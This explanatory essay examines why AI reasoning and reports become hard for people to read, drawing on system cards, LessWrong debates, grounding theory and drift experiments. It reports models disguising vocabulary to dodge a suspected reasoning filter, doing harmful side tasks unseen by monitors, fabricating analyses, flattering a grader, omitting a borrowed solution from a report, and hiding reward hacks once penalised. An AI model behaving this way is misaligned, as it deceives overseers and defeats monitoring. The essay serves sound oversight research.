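Anthropic also scores its models in an automated audit. AI investigators put each model through about 1,450 scenarios twice, and an AI judge rates the results on several dozen traits, including "illegible thinking", which means reasoning text that is unlike a human's and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this trait than the earlier models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. In one milder example, Mythos 5 put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English phrase while investigating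 what looked like tampering with its experiment files.

The model's score for unfaithful thinking, where the reasoning would mislead a reader about the reply or the reply would mislead a reader about the reasoning, was similar to those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. On this measure, the text became harder to read without becoming less faithful. However, the judge can compare the reasoning only with what the model says and does, not with the model's internal computation.

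These changes look like by-products of training, but Anthropic also recorded one case of deliberate disguise. Because of a setup error, several copies of Mythos 5 shared a folder while solving maths problems, and they began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This single incident shows that a model can change its wording because of who it thinks is reading.

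### Where the measure stands in later models

Anthropic has repeated the audit for newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports more illegible thinking but less unfaithful thinking than in Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the new model scored slightly above Opus 5 on both traits and below Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

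From least to most illegible, the models rank Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, followed by Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The illegibility score has fallen since Mythos 5 but remains above its earlier level. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, so the text has not become steadily stranger as models have become more capable. The scores depend on which scenarios the audit includes, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models.

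Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% it found for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the sentence, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Because this measure counts only non-Latin scripts, it would miss a word like "scoreboard".

### Jose's 14 models and the hosting problem

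Arun Jose compared a wider set of 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Claude models was notably easier to read. Larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained in the same way, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

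To test whether the illegible parts helped the model answer correctly, Jose cut the reasoning at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to contribute something. This test can't show what they contribute, because the cut removes both any useful steps among the nonsense and the extra computation that comes with writing more text.

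Some of the illegibility had another source. R1 is an open model that many companies host, and Jose's R1 test used a host called Targon. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, repeated the test through another host, Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs gave R1 three attempts at each of 100 hard science questions, without the multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

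| | Jose's run on Targon | nostalgebraist's run on Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Novita run was both easier to read and more accurate. On the questions where Targon's texts averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, Targon should have done better. A fault in Targon's setup is a simpler explanation for both the illegibility and the errors. DeepSeek's own service no longer offered R1, so nobody could use it to check this explanation.

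Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still thinks illegible reasoning may help a model reach the right answer, even if readable reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agrees that the rerun didn't test this. Jose also analyzed 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy, though many individual questions did show a correlation, positive on some and negative on others.

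The rerun also fits better with the results of Emmons and colleagues, who had graded R1 as almost perfectly legible. The remaining differences may partly reflect Jose's scoring method, since Jose received feedback that GPT-4o gave poor scores to some text that was legible but hard to follow.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a more practical test, in which a weaker model receives part of a reasoning text and tries to continue it successfully. A second part of the measure rewards efficiency by penalising steps that closely resemble earlier ones and giving a text of n tokens a score of 1/n for length. Suppose the payroll agent's shorthand takes 15 tokens and the full explanation takes 30. The shorthand scores 0.067 for length and the explanation 0.033, although the explanation is easier for a newcomer to follow. The first part of the measure would detect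 the problem if the weaker model couldn't work out what "rnd<sum" meant.

### Strange text can still be informative

A monitor usually needs to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model is breaking a rule, and strange text may still contain the answer. In one scenario, o3 considered using code when its instructions forbade it. The surrounding text is garbled, but o3 expressed this thought clearly when it wrote "there is no penalty for using code—they can't know?"

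A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites broader evidence for the same point, from a comparison of how well monitors could use models' reasoning. In it, o3 did about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini and the Chinese model Kimi K2. At maximum reasoning effort, o3 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning was known for being clean and readable.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 maths and physics questions with known routes to the answer, and the model's reasoning mentioned one of those routes about as often as the reasoning of earlier Claude models did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. In the Institute's tests, Mythos 5 could often carry out a harmful side task without writing any reasoning for a monitor to interpret.

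Plain wording helps when the reasoning does mention a problem. During training, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a cube-folding puzzle, writing "answer commonly B?" in its reasoning. It then gave the user an analysis of the cube's diagonals that it had never carried out. Anthropic could see the mismatch because the guess was in plain English.

### Is drift the default?

1a3orn and nostalgebraist both think that strange reasoning text comes mainly from particular faults in how developers train their models. Schoen thinks that meanings drift whenever training rewards only results, unless the developer acts to prevent it. The three have argued about this at length on LessWrong. None of them believes that a model has invented a language from nothing, and all three doubt that the long repetitions are useful.

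1a3orn examined DeepSeek's V3.2, a model whose training penalised length. As the model works through puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its reasoning gets terser, dropping verbs and spaces and shortening "Dog" to "Dg". But the abbreviations don't save tokens, because "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. When 1a3orn wrote out the full words in a 92-token passage, it fell to 89 tokens.

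1a3orn also points to a Chinese spelling mistake of the kind people make when they type by sound, replacing one character with another that is pronounced the same. A model does not type, so it would make this mistake only by imitating people who do. 1a3orn concludes that V3.2 is reproducing the cramped, hurried notes of people in its training data.

nostalgebraist's argument comes from comparing developers. In nostalgebraist's experience, reasoning text from Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, and the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models is much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had much more reinforcement learning, so they should be at least as strange if such training were enough to cause drift. nostalgebraist suspects that a good starting point keeps later training on a readable path. 1a3orn adds that a developer who trains a new model on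 an old one's reasoning will pass on its habits, which could explain why GPT-5 shares some of o3's odd words.

Schoen replies that we can learn little from readable text when the developer may have trained the reasoning to be readable. DeepSeek did this for R1 after R1-Zero's text became hard to follow. Anthropic directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning of its earlier Claude models and trained later ones on text those models had written. Anthropic says that even with Mythos 5, technical errors let the reasoning affect training in a small fraction of episodes. Schoen adds that o3's heavy repetition seems to have come almost entirely from safety training, whereas its shifts in meaning had appeared before that training.

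nostalgebraist objects that this makes Schoen's view very hard to test, because illegible text counts in its favour and legible text only suggests a hidden countermeasure. Known countermeasures don't always work, either. OpenAI trained o3's reasoning directly during safety training, and in some respects it became less legible.

The two sides make different predictions. If 1a3orn and nostalgebraist are right, strange wording should vary more with the developer than with the amount of reinforcement learning, and a developer should be able to remove it without making the model worse. If Schoen is right, word meanings should shift in any model that trains long enough on results alone, and begin to shift again when a developer stops training the reasoning to be readable.

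The reasoning of Mythos 5, a model from a different developer, also became illegible late in training, which is evidence that o3 is not a special case. But the severe examples came from a few tasks with very long reasoning, and Mythos 5.1 is both more capable and easier to read. Anthropic may have fixed a fault or added pressure against drift, and the scores don't show which.

A fair experiment would start several training runs from the same model and reward the same results, varying only whether the reward also depends on the wording of the reasoning. It would have to track changes in meaning as well as odd words. Much of the evidence against Schoen concerns whether text looks like ordinary English, and a sentence about "watchers" looks ordinary even if the model has given the word a new meaning. 1a3orn accepts that a model may give an ordinary word a slightly more specialised meaning, but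 regards this as jargon, not a new language.

### Words that nobody accepted

Clark and Brennan's theory helps explain why these terms are hard for outsiders to understand. When o3 began using "watchers" for whoever grades it, it had no partner to accept or question the new sense. The researchers who later found the word were overhearers, and unlike the late listeners in Schober and Clark's study, they couldn't assume that anyone had agreed on what it meant.

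A model's reasoning text has to be useful to its own later steps, which somewhat limits drift. But those steps can use the whole run as context, so a word can work well in one run and mean something different in another. That may be why Schoen finds no stable meanings for such words, though nobody has tested this.

Mythos 5's return to ordinary language before a reply or a tool call fits this reading. A person can object to a confusing reply, and a program will reject a command it can't parse, but nothing responds to the reasoning in between. Training could produce the same pattern without any grounding, because confusing replies and broken commands tend to lower the reward directly. So the change of style doesn't show that the model is adjusting to what a reader knows.

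Asking a model afterwards what its odd words meant may not help much. nostalgebraist has found that models seem confused by their own odd words when they see them in a user's message. Schoen doubts that this shows the words are meaningless, because a model may treat its reasoning and a user's messages as separate channels. If Schoen is right, a word could be useful in a model's reasoning even though the model can't explain it in conversation.

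The reasoning text may also have no meaning to explain. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill warns that nothing guarantees that such text means anything.

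## Observed drift in messages written for people

Users of Anthropic's 2026 models have complained that working shorthand appears in messages addressed to them. If Clark and Brennan are right, though, private terms should cause less lasting trouble in replies and reports than in reasoning text, because the reader can ask what they mean.

### Dense reports from Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic collected comments from employees and outside users who tried it. Some found its writing dense and hard to follow in places, and said it volunteered less explanation of what it was doing. Having less explanation makes the dense writing a more serious problem, because a reader who was told little during the work has less context for interpreting an unfamiliar term at the end. Anthropic says that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with past models, and that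 some of it did not match the trends it found when it measured related behaviour more precisely.

Anthropic writes in its prompting guide for Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, that after many tool calls the model can write in shorthand joined by arrows, go too deep into technical detail, or refer to thinking that the user never saw. In the last case, it treats its own reasoning as common ground. Mythos 5 usually dropped its strangest notation before replying to people, but these reports suggest that some of its working vocabulary remained.

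### The "re-grounding" instruction

Anthropic suggests that developers add an instruction about this drift to their prompts. Under this instruction, the model may use terse shorthand between tool calls, but its final message is for a reader who saw none of that work. After a long unattended run, it should write the message "as a re-grounding, not a continuation of your working thread", and either drop the vocabulary it built up while working or introduce it again.

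The advice resembles Clark and Brennan's point that writers should revise before sending when the reader cannot respond at once. The table relates the main parts of the advice to their theory.

| What the model should do | Part of grounding | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Open with the outcome | A clearer presentation | Whether the reader understands the outcome as the agent does |
| Explain what it needs from the reader as if new | A presentation that invites a reply | Whether her reply shows understanding |
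| Drop labels it coined, or reintroduce them | Repair before the reader sees the problem | Whether the agent recognises which labels are private |
| Explain each file or other identifier in its own plain clause | A presentation in small parts | Whether she has followed one part before the next begins |
| Choose clarity over brevity | More work by the writer to save the reader's | How much explanation is enough |

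The agent does everything in the first column alone. A well-written message can make acceptance easier, but only the reader can give evidence that she understood it.

The instruction comes closest to producing evidence that the reader has understood when the agent says what it needs from her, because her answer is a relevant next turn. How much the answer shows depends on the question. If the agent asks for permission and she types "yes", she may have understood very little, since "yes" would fit almost any request. If it asks which payroll months she considers finished, her answer could reveal a misunderstanding.

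Anthropic also recommends a tool that lets an agent show the user a message during a run. The developer's software displays the message and returns an acknowledgement to the agent, which confirms delivery but not that anyone read or understood the message. If the product also lets the user reply, she can at least question a label before the agent spends another day building on it.

Anthropic gives no figures for how well the re-grounding instruction works. It does report that a separate instruction, which tells the model to check every claim about its progress against tool output, nearly eliminated made-up status reports in its tests. But a claim can pass such a check and still mislead the reader. For example, "February is settled" could be true in the payroll agent's sense of "settled" but false in the usual sense.

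### A status report in shorthand, and a rewrite

Suppose the payroll agent finishes a two-day run with this message:

> Penny-shear fixed: swap → rerun → March green. February settled. Bank leg needs your go.

Five of its terms have no basis in common ground, at least in the sense the agent intends.

| Term | What the agent means | What the overseer can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Penny-shear | Rounding each wage before adding them up | Nothing, and she knows it |
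| Swap | Adding the wages first and rounding afterwards | Two things changed places, but she can't tell which |
| Green | The total matches the accounts department's figure | Some check succeeded |
| Settled | Set aside, unchecked | February is finished |
| Bank leg | Sending the corrected March file to the bank | Something involving the bank remains to be done |

A version that follows Anthropic's advice might read:

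> The March payroll total is now correct. It was three cents too low because the program rounded each wage before adding it to the total. It now adds the wages first and rounds once, and the new total matches the accounts department's figure. I have not checked February. May I send the corrected March file to the bank?

The first message has 13 words and the second has 56. At four words a second, the overseer needs about 3 seconds to read the first and 14 to read the second. If she then spends 20 seconds asking about the unfamiliar terms in the first message and 14 reading the answer, the short message takes her 37 seconds in all. A model can produce the 43 extra words in the longer message very quickly. These times are invented, but they illustrate how a message that saves the writer effort can increase the total effort for writer and reader.

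Repair may also leave the worst misunderstanding uncorrected. The overseer probably won't ask about "settled", so if the agent explains only the terms she asks about, she will still believe that February is finished. The rewrite prevents this because the agent states that it hasn't checked February.

The longer version isn't always better. Someone who had discussed the rounding error with the agent an hour earlier might need only "March is fixed, but I haven't checked February." Anthropic advises shortening a message by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than by compressing its sentences. Here the agent could leave out the cause of the March error but should keep the warning about February.

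### What users complained about

Complaints about this style have spread well beyond Anthropic's pilot users. According to mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a guide for users of AI coding tools, a July 2026 thread about it on Reddit's r/ClaudeAI drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in its first day. The original poster said that Claude invents concepts and builds them into specifications and plans without defining them.

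One commenter's software contained the term "initialVerification", which Claude began shortening to "IV" everywhere. The commenter joked that this could mean "intravenous" or the Roman numeral four, and wrote automatic rules to reject such terms. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the commenter refused a presentation and automated the refusal so that it would last.

Other commenters defended some of the vocabulary. Programmers were using "footgun", a term for a feature that makes it easy to harm yourself by accident, long before Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the style, reports finding, after looking more closely, that many of Claude's expressions already existed in technical fields Deng knew less well. Claude can draw on precise terms from more fields than any one person is likely to know.

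A term can be well established among some people and still be new to the reader. She can look up "footgun", but she can learn what "IV" stands for only from the agent or its earlier work. A list of Claude's favourite words includes both kinds of term, although they need different repairs.

Deng has also started calling things "byte-identical" after spending a lot of time with coding agents. Pickering and Garrod would expect this kind of copying. Deng points out that people who learn the style no longer have to keep asking for simpler explanations. But then the people are the ones adapting, as participants did in the puzzle experiment when they adopted GPT-4.1's identification numbers.

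Just banning words didn't work well for mcp.directory. When told not to use "blast radius", a term for how much a faulty change could damage, Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. When told only to write simply, it began explaining what an API is to software developers, who already know. Both instructions changed Claude's wording without giving it a better idea of what its readers knew.

The jargon may also grow stronger when agents work together. Blockchain.News' *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed this in long runs with several Fable agents. One explanation from grounding theory is that agents that respond to each other can accept terms the user never sees. But the observation is one person's impression, and a single agent's vocabulary might drift as much over a run of the same length.

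Self-selected reports like these are good evidence that the problem exists and of the forms it takes. They can't establish how common it is, because people who understood their reports had little reason to post, and some who upvoted the thread may have disliked the style without being confused by it. They also miss the misunderstandings that should worry an overseer most, which are the ones readers don't notice, such as taking "settled" in its usual sense when the AI meant something else.

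### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5's successor uses little unexplained jargon, but that its prose is sometimes denser, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Anthropic suggests telling the model to avoid "mannered prose", such as "a dial worth turning" where "a parameter worth varying" would do. A reader may know every word of the first phrase and still have to work out what it refers to.

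Fable 5.1 also writes fewer updates than Fable 5 during long runs. Anthropic recommends asking for brief updates and a closing recap that makes sense on its own. The model may also run a command to "show" the user output that the product never displays. The user is then in Clark and Brennan's state 0, unaware that the model has presented anything, while the model may continue as if she had seen it. To solve this, Anthropic suggests telling the model what the user can see, a fact about their common ground that it couldn't have worked out from the conversation.

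Another recommendation for unattended work is to tell the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. This may make repair less likely. Anthropic warns that the model may then ask less often about ambiguous requests, and chat models already ask far less often than people do. Not stopping to ask saves time, but a misunderstanding can affect more of the work before anyone notices.

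Anthropic also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for Claude in its consumer apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the versions for Fable 5 and 5.1. The new one tells Claude to be brief and to give a high-level summary unless the person asks for more. This suits a chat, where the person can ask for more in one line, but someone reading a report on two days of unattended work may not know which missing detail to ask for.

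In the new prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude not to say "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Those words can sound insincere, but they rarely make it unclear what a sentence refers to. Anthropic doesn't publish the corresponding prompts for Claude Code, its coding tool, which was the main subject of the Reddit complaints. Breunig (2026) argues in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that such revisions show developers adjusting to models and products that keep changing. A new instruction is evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to behave differently, but it doesn't show that Claude's behaviour changed as a result.

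### Who is the message for?

An agent may have learned its reporting style from the reactions of a different reader than the person who reads its reports. In some of the coding tasks used to train Mythos 5, another AI model graded its behavior, and the grade affected the reward. Anthropic found signs in Mythos 5's internal activity that it was taking this grader into account, usually without writing about it. These signs became more common during training, mainly in tasks where the grader was easiest to exploit.

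To test whether a model's awareness of a grader affected its messages to users, researchers weakened the internal activity associated with being graded. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, but its solutions changed little. So the model's awareness of a grader was partly responsible for how it described its work.

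Anthropic ran these tests on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one it released. It also found little awareness of a grader in records of real internal use. Making the training tasks look more like real requests made the three habits less common but reduced awareness of the grader only modestly, so other features of the tasks must matter too. Anthropic regards the effects as mostly superficial and found no significant effect on more serious alignment traits.

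During training, the model's messages are nominally addressed to the user, but the grader's response determines which messages the model learns to write. This matters for grounding because it affects how well a message shows that the model understood a request. Suppose an overseer reads, "As you asked, I left February open." This would be fairly good evidence that a person had taken in her request, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from a model whose training rewarded such statements.

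One coding agent found a finished reference solution in its project's history and used it. No rule forbade this, but in its reasoning the agent presented the choice as ordinary engineering, and its final report didn't mention the reference. Replacing jargon in the report would not have helped an overseer, who could have understood every word without learning where the solution came from.

Anthropic's experiment didn't measure jargon, but graders could plausibly encourage it. An AI grader that has seen a whole run has the context to interpret "penny-shear" and no reason to penalise it, but the person who receives only the final message lacks that context. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with graders that see the entire run and another with graders that see only the final message, then asking new readers to explain both models' reports.

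### Agreements that were never made

A clear report can also leave a false record. Agents that work with someone for months save notes and consult them later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents remember which of their proposals the user accepted.

Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios around an assistant's proposal to a user, each with five versions: the user accepts the proposal, ignores it, revises it or limits it to certain situations, or the assistant never makes it. This gave 800 tests, set in invented histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. In one scenario, the assistant offers to decline future cold sales pitches without consulting the user. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, but should consult the user first if they moved on without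 answering.

They measured sensitivity by comparing the accepted and ignored versions of each scenario. Each pair's score is a × b, where a is 1 if the agent correctly acts on the accepted proposal, b is 1 if it correctly asks about the ignored one, and each is 0 otherwise. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0 on every pair, and one that chose by coin toss would average 0.25.

The four models scored between 0 and 0.23 with the existing memory systems, because the agents tended to do the same thing whether or not the user had agreed. A second measure tested whether agents kept to the limits users had placed on accepted proposals, and the best score was 0.43. These were smaller, faster models, so the most capable models might do better.

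Compression was only part of the cause. In 46% of its errors, the memory system LangMem had lost the necessary information while writing its notes. But agents given the complete conversations also made errors, and in 71% of those the evidence was available to them. Agents did better when Chen and colleagues told them whether the user had accepted each proposal, as well as what it contained. With reasoning switched on, the DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.73.

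Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, wrote misleading notes. They recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. An overseer who checked these notes would find a clear statement of something she had never agreed to.

The same could happen to vocabulary, although the study tested actions, not the meanings of words. Suppose the payroll agent suggests using "settled" for months it has set aside, and the overseer answers only the question about the bank. If the agent's memory then records "settled" as an agreed term, the agent may use the word in every later report without explaining it. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the agent has stored a presentation as if the overseer had accepted it.

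Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping a separate record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which parts of the conversation support the entry. Before any consequential action, the agent's software checks the record and, if necessary, the original conversation. When complete conversations were available, this method raised sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.56 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.13 to 0.49 for the Qwen model. With LangMem, the share of actions that Qwen took without authorisation fell from 44% to 8%.

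Anthropic gives related advice for summarising long conversations with Fable 5.1. The summary should state exactly what the user and the model decided or agreed, and keep the user's contributions close to their original wording. It should also list options that came up and questions that remain open. The model could list an unanswered proposal there, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly ask it to record whether the user accepted each proposal.

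Real conversations are harder to classify than the invented ones. In a set of real chats, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24.3%. In a further test, agents responded to these two situations in much the same way. An agent that waits for an explicit "yes" will therefore ask about many things the user has already accepted, but if it treats silence as agreement, it will act on proposals the user may not have noticed.

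## Attempts to preserve or teach a shared vocabulary

Recording who agreed to what does not affect an agent's language. Other researchers have tried to stop the language from changing, train models to shorten it as human partners do, or teach people the concepts behind it. The earliest of these experiments predate today's reasoning models by several years.

### Agents that lost their English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging typed messages. Each program had its own values for the items, hidden from the other, and both scored zero if they recorded different deals. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised negotiating, with a reward for the points they won.

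When both programs learned from this practice, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one keep learning and left its partner as it was after learning to imitate people. After every four updates from practice, they also updated the learner once on the human conversations.

If the learner had made up a word for "hat", its fixed partner could not have learned what the word meant, and the two would have been less likely to record the same deal. The learner still became a better negotiator, averaging 7.1 points to 4.2 against a program trained only by imitation. Its language moved slightly away from people's. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicted real human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though a change of strategy may account for part of the rise.

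Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift more precisely with two translation programs, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. After ordinary translation training, the two programs were trained together. In this stage, the first program's reward depended on the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence given the English, and did not directly measure the English itself.

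Lee and colleagues then tried two additions to the reward. The first was a fluency score from a language model trained on Wikipedia text, based on how probable each message was as English. The second was a meaning score from an image program, based on how well the message matched the photograph that the sentence described. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

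| Training | French to English | French to German, via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First program frozen, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for correct German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German, fluency and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the two programs were trained only to produce good German, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. The first program turned a sentence about an old man in a black jacket into "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", with "table" repeated several more times. The second program had adapted to this English, and its German still described an older man in black.

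In one version of the system, the first program wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences that should have mentioned a child. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the programs must have developed this meaning during joint training. An English speaker would read "a punk sitting" in the usual sense and misunderstand it, as with the payroll agent's "settled".

The fluency reward restored much of the grammar but not all of the meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of "democracy is a political system", a fluent English sentence that two programs could use as a code for two elephants and a lion. Messages trained for fluency without the pictures were slightly more probable as English than messages trained with both, but they were further from the human translations. When the reward included both fluency and pictures, Lee and colleagues found no swaps like "punk".

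The programs with both extra rewards kept their English and produced better German than the programs that were free to drift. Freezing the first program also preserved its English, but made the German noticeably worse because the program could no longer adapt to the new kind of sentence.

These were small programs, and every sentence they translated described a photograph. The photograph fixed what the words were about, however the two programs used them. In the payroll example, the accounts department's records could similarly help fix the meaning of "settled", but in abstract reasoning there may be nothing comparable to check the words against.

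### Rewarding readable reasoning

Like the fluency reward, DeepSeek's reward for words in the target language concerns the form of the text and would not penalize "punk". It was also only one of the changes DeepSeek made between R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning by R1-Zero that the company had filtered and human annotators had corrected. R1's more readable text therefore can't be credited to the reward alone.

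According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of several research projects, DeepSeek accepted the small loss in performance because the reward made the text better match people's preferences. The company still listed language mixing outside Chinese and English as an open problem.

A reward for each reasoning step would come closer to checking meaning. DeepSeek considered one but dropped it because it found steps in general reasoning hard to define and their correctness hard to judge. It also concluded that a model would learn to exploit any AI system that graded the steps. So the company kept the check that was easy to automate, which couldn't detect a change in meaning.

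### Solutions written for a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a second model, the verifier, could check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school maths problems.

Researchers first trained a model only to produce correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling sound solutions from faulty ones.

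Their alternative was a game between two models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that estimates whether they are correct. The prover is sometimes instructed to be helpful, which means writing a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and sometimes to be sneaky, which means writing a wrong one that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and another round begins.

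The prover's reward depends on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V is above zero, the reward is V for a correct answer in the helpful role or a wrong answer in the sneaky role, and −V otherwise. If V is zero or less, the reward is −1.

Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions. A correct solution with a V of 2 receives a reward of 2, and a wrong one with the same V receives −2. Another correct solution, in notation too cramped for the verifier to follow, might have a V of −0.5, which gives it a reward of −1. R1-Zero's reward would have been the same for both correct solutions.

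In the main test with people, 75 contractors gave nearly 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before the game began, and far more of them were correct. Training against a small model had made the text clearer to people, which Kirchner and colleagues had not expected.

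This reduced the model's accuracy on these problems to about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing budget worked well. When the verifier was a tenth of that size, training became unstable, and one solution consisted largely of promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings may explain part of this.

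In grounding terms, the verifier stands in for an addressee, and its score serves as a sign of acceptance. But the method has no step for asking what a word means or for explaining it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest longer exchanges as future work. Their measure of legibility covers only whether a reader can tell right solutions from wrong ones. A contractor could do that by redoing the arithmetic, without understanding every term or learning how the model reached its answer. The method also requires known answers, which an overseer often lacks.

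### Removing the tax with a translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed avoiding the accuracy cost by letting one model reason in any form and training another to make the result readable. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correct answers, stopped its training, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier.

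On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% of the time with its translator, so the loss of accuracy had almost disappeared. A model trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. That gap may overstate the translator's benefit, because Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary model had no room to reason before it wrote its solution, which may partly explain its poor result.

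The experiment included no human readers. The paper reports only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised as training went on. The experiment shows that a readable version need not reduce accuracy, but not how much better people would follow the result.

Under this arrangement, overseers who receive the translation get text written for a reader. Those who read the solver's own reasoning gain nothing and may end up worse off, because a developer with a good translator has less reason to keep the original readable.

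### When readable text becomes weaker evidence

Rewards and penalties can also change what a model discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text as well. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task properly.

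Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

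To illustrate how this affects a reader, suppose the model hacks 100 of 1,000 tasks at first and never mentions hacking in its reasoning on honest solutions. With 11.2% of the hacks unmentioned, about 11 of the 911 solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking are hacks, or 1.2%. If hacking then rises by 26%, to 126 tasks, and the model leaves 36.4% of those unmentioned, about 46 of 920 such solutions are hacks, or 5%. A solution whose reasoning contains nothing suspicious is now about four times as likely to be a hack. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would show the problem shrinking by more than half.

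This could have happened without the reasoning becoming any harder to read. Before the penalty, reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut was fairly good evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Afterwards, it could also mean that training had discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in Google's post on the model's safety, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

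Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it informative. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, reports experiments in simple artificial settings that penalised only the model's output. When the penalty was for admitting to a certain form of cheating, the model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. The same happened when the penalty was for mentioning information relevant to completing the task. A developer who trains a model to write inoffensive reports could therefore make its reasoning less informative without scoring the reasoning.

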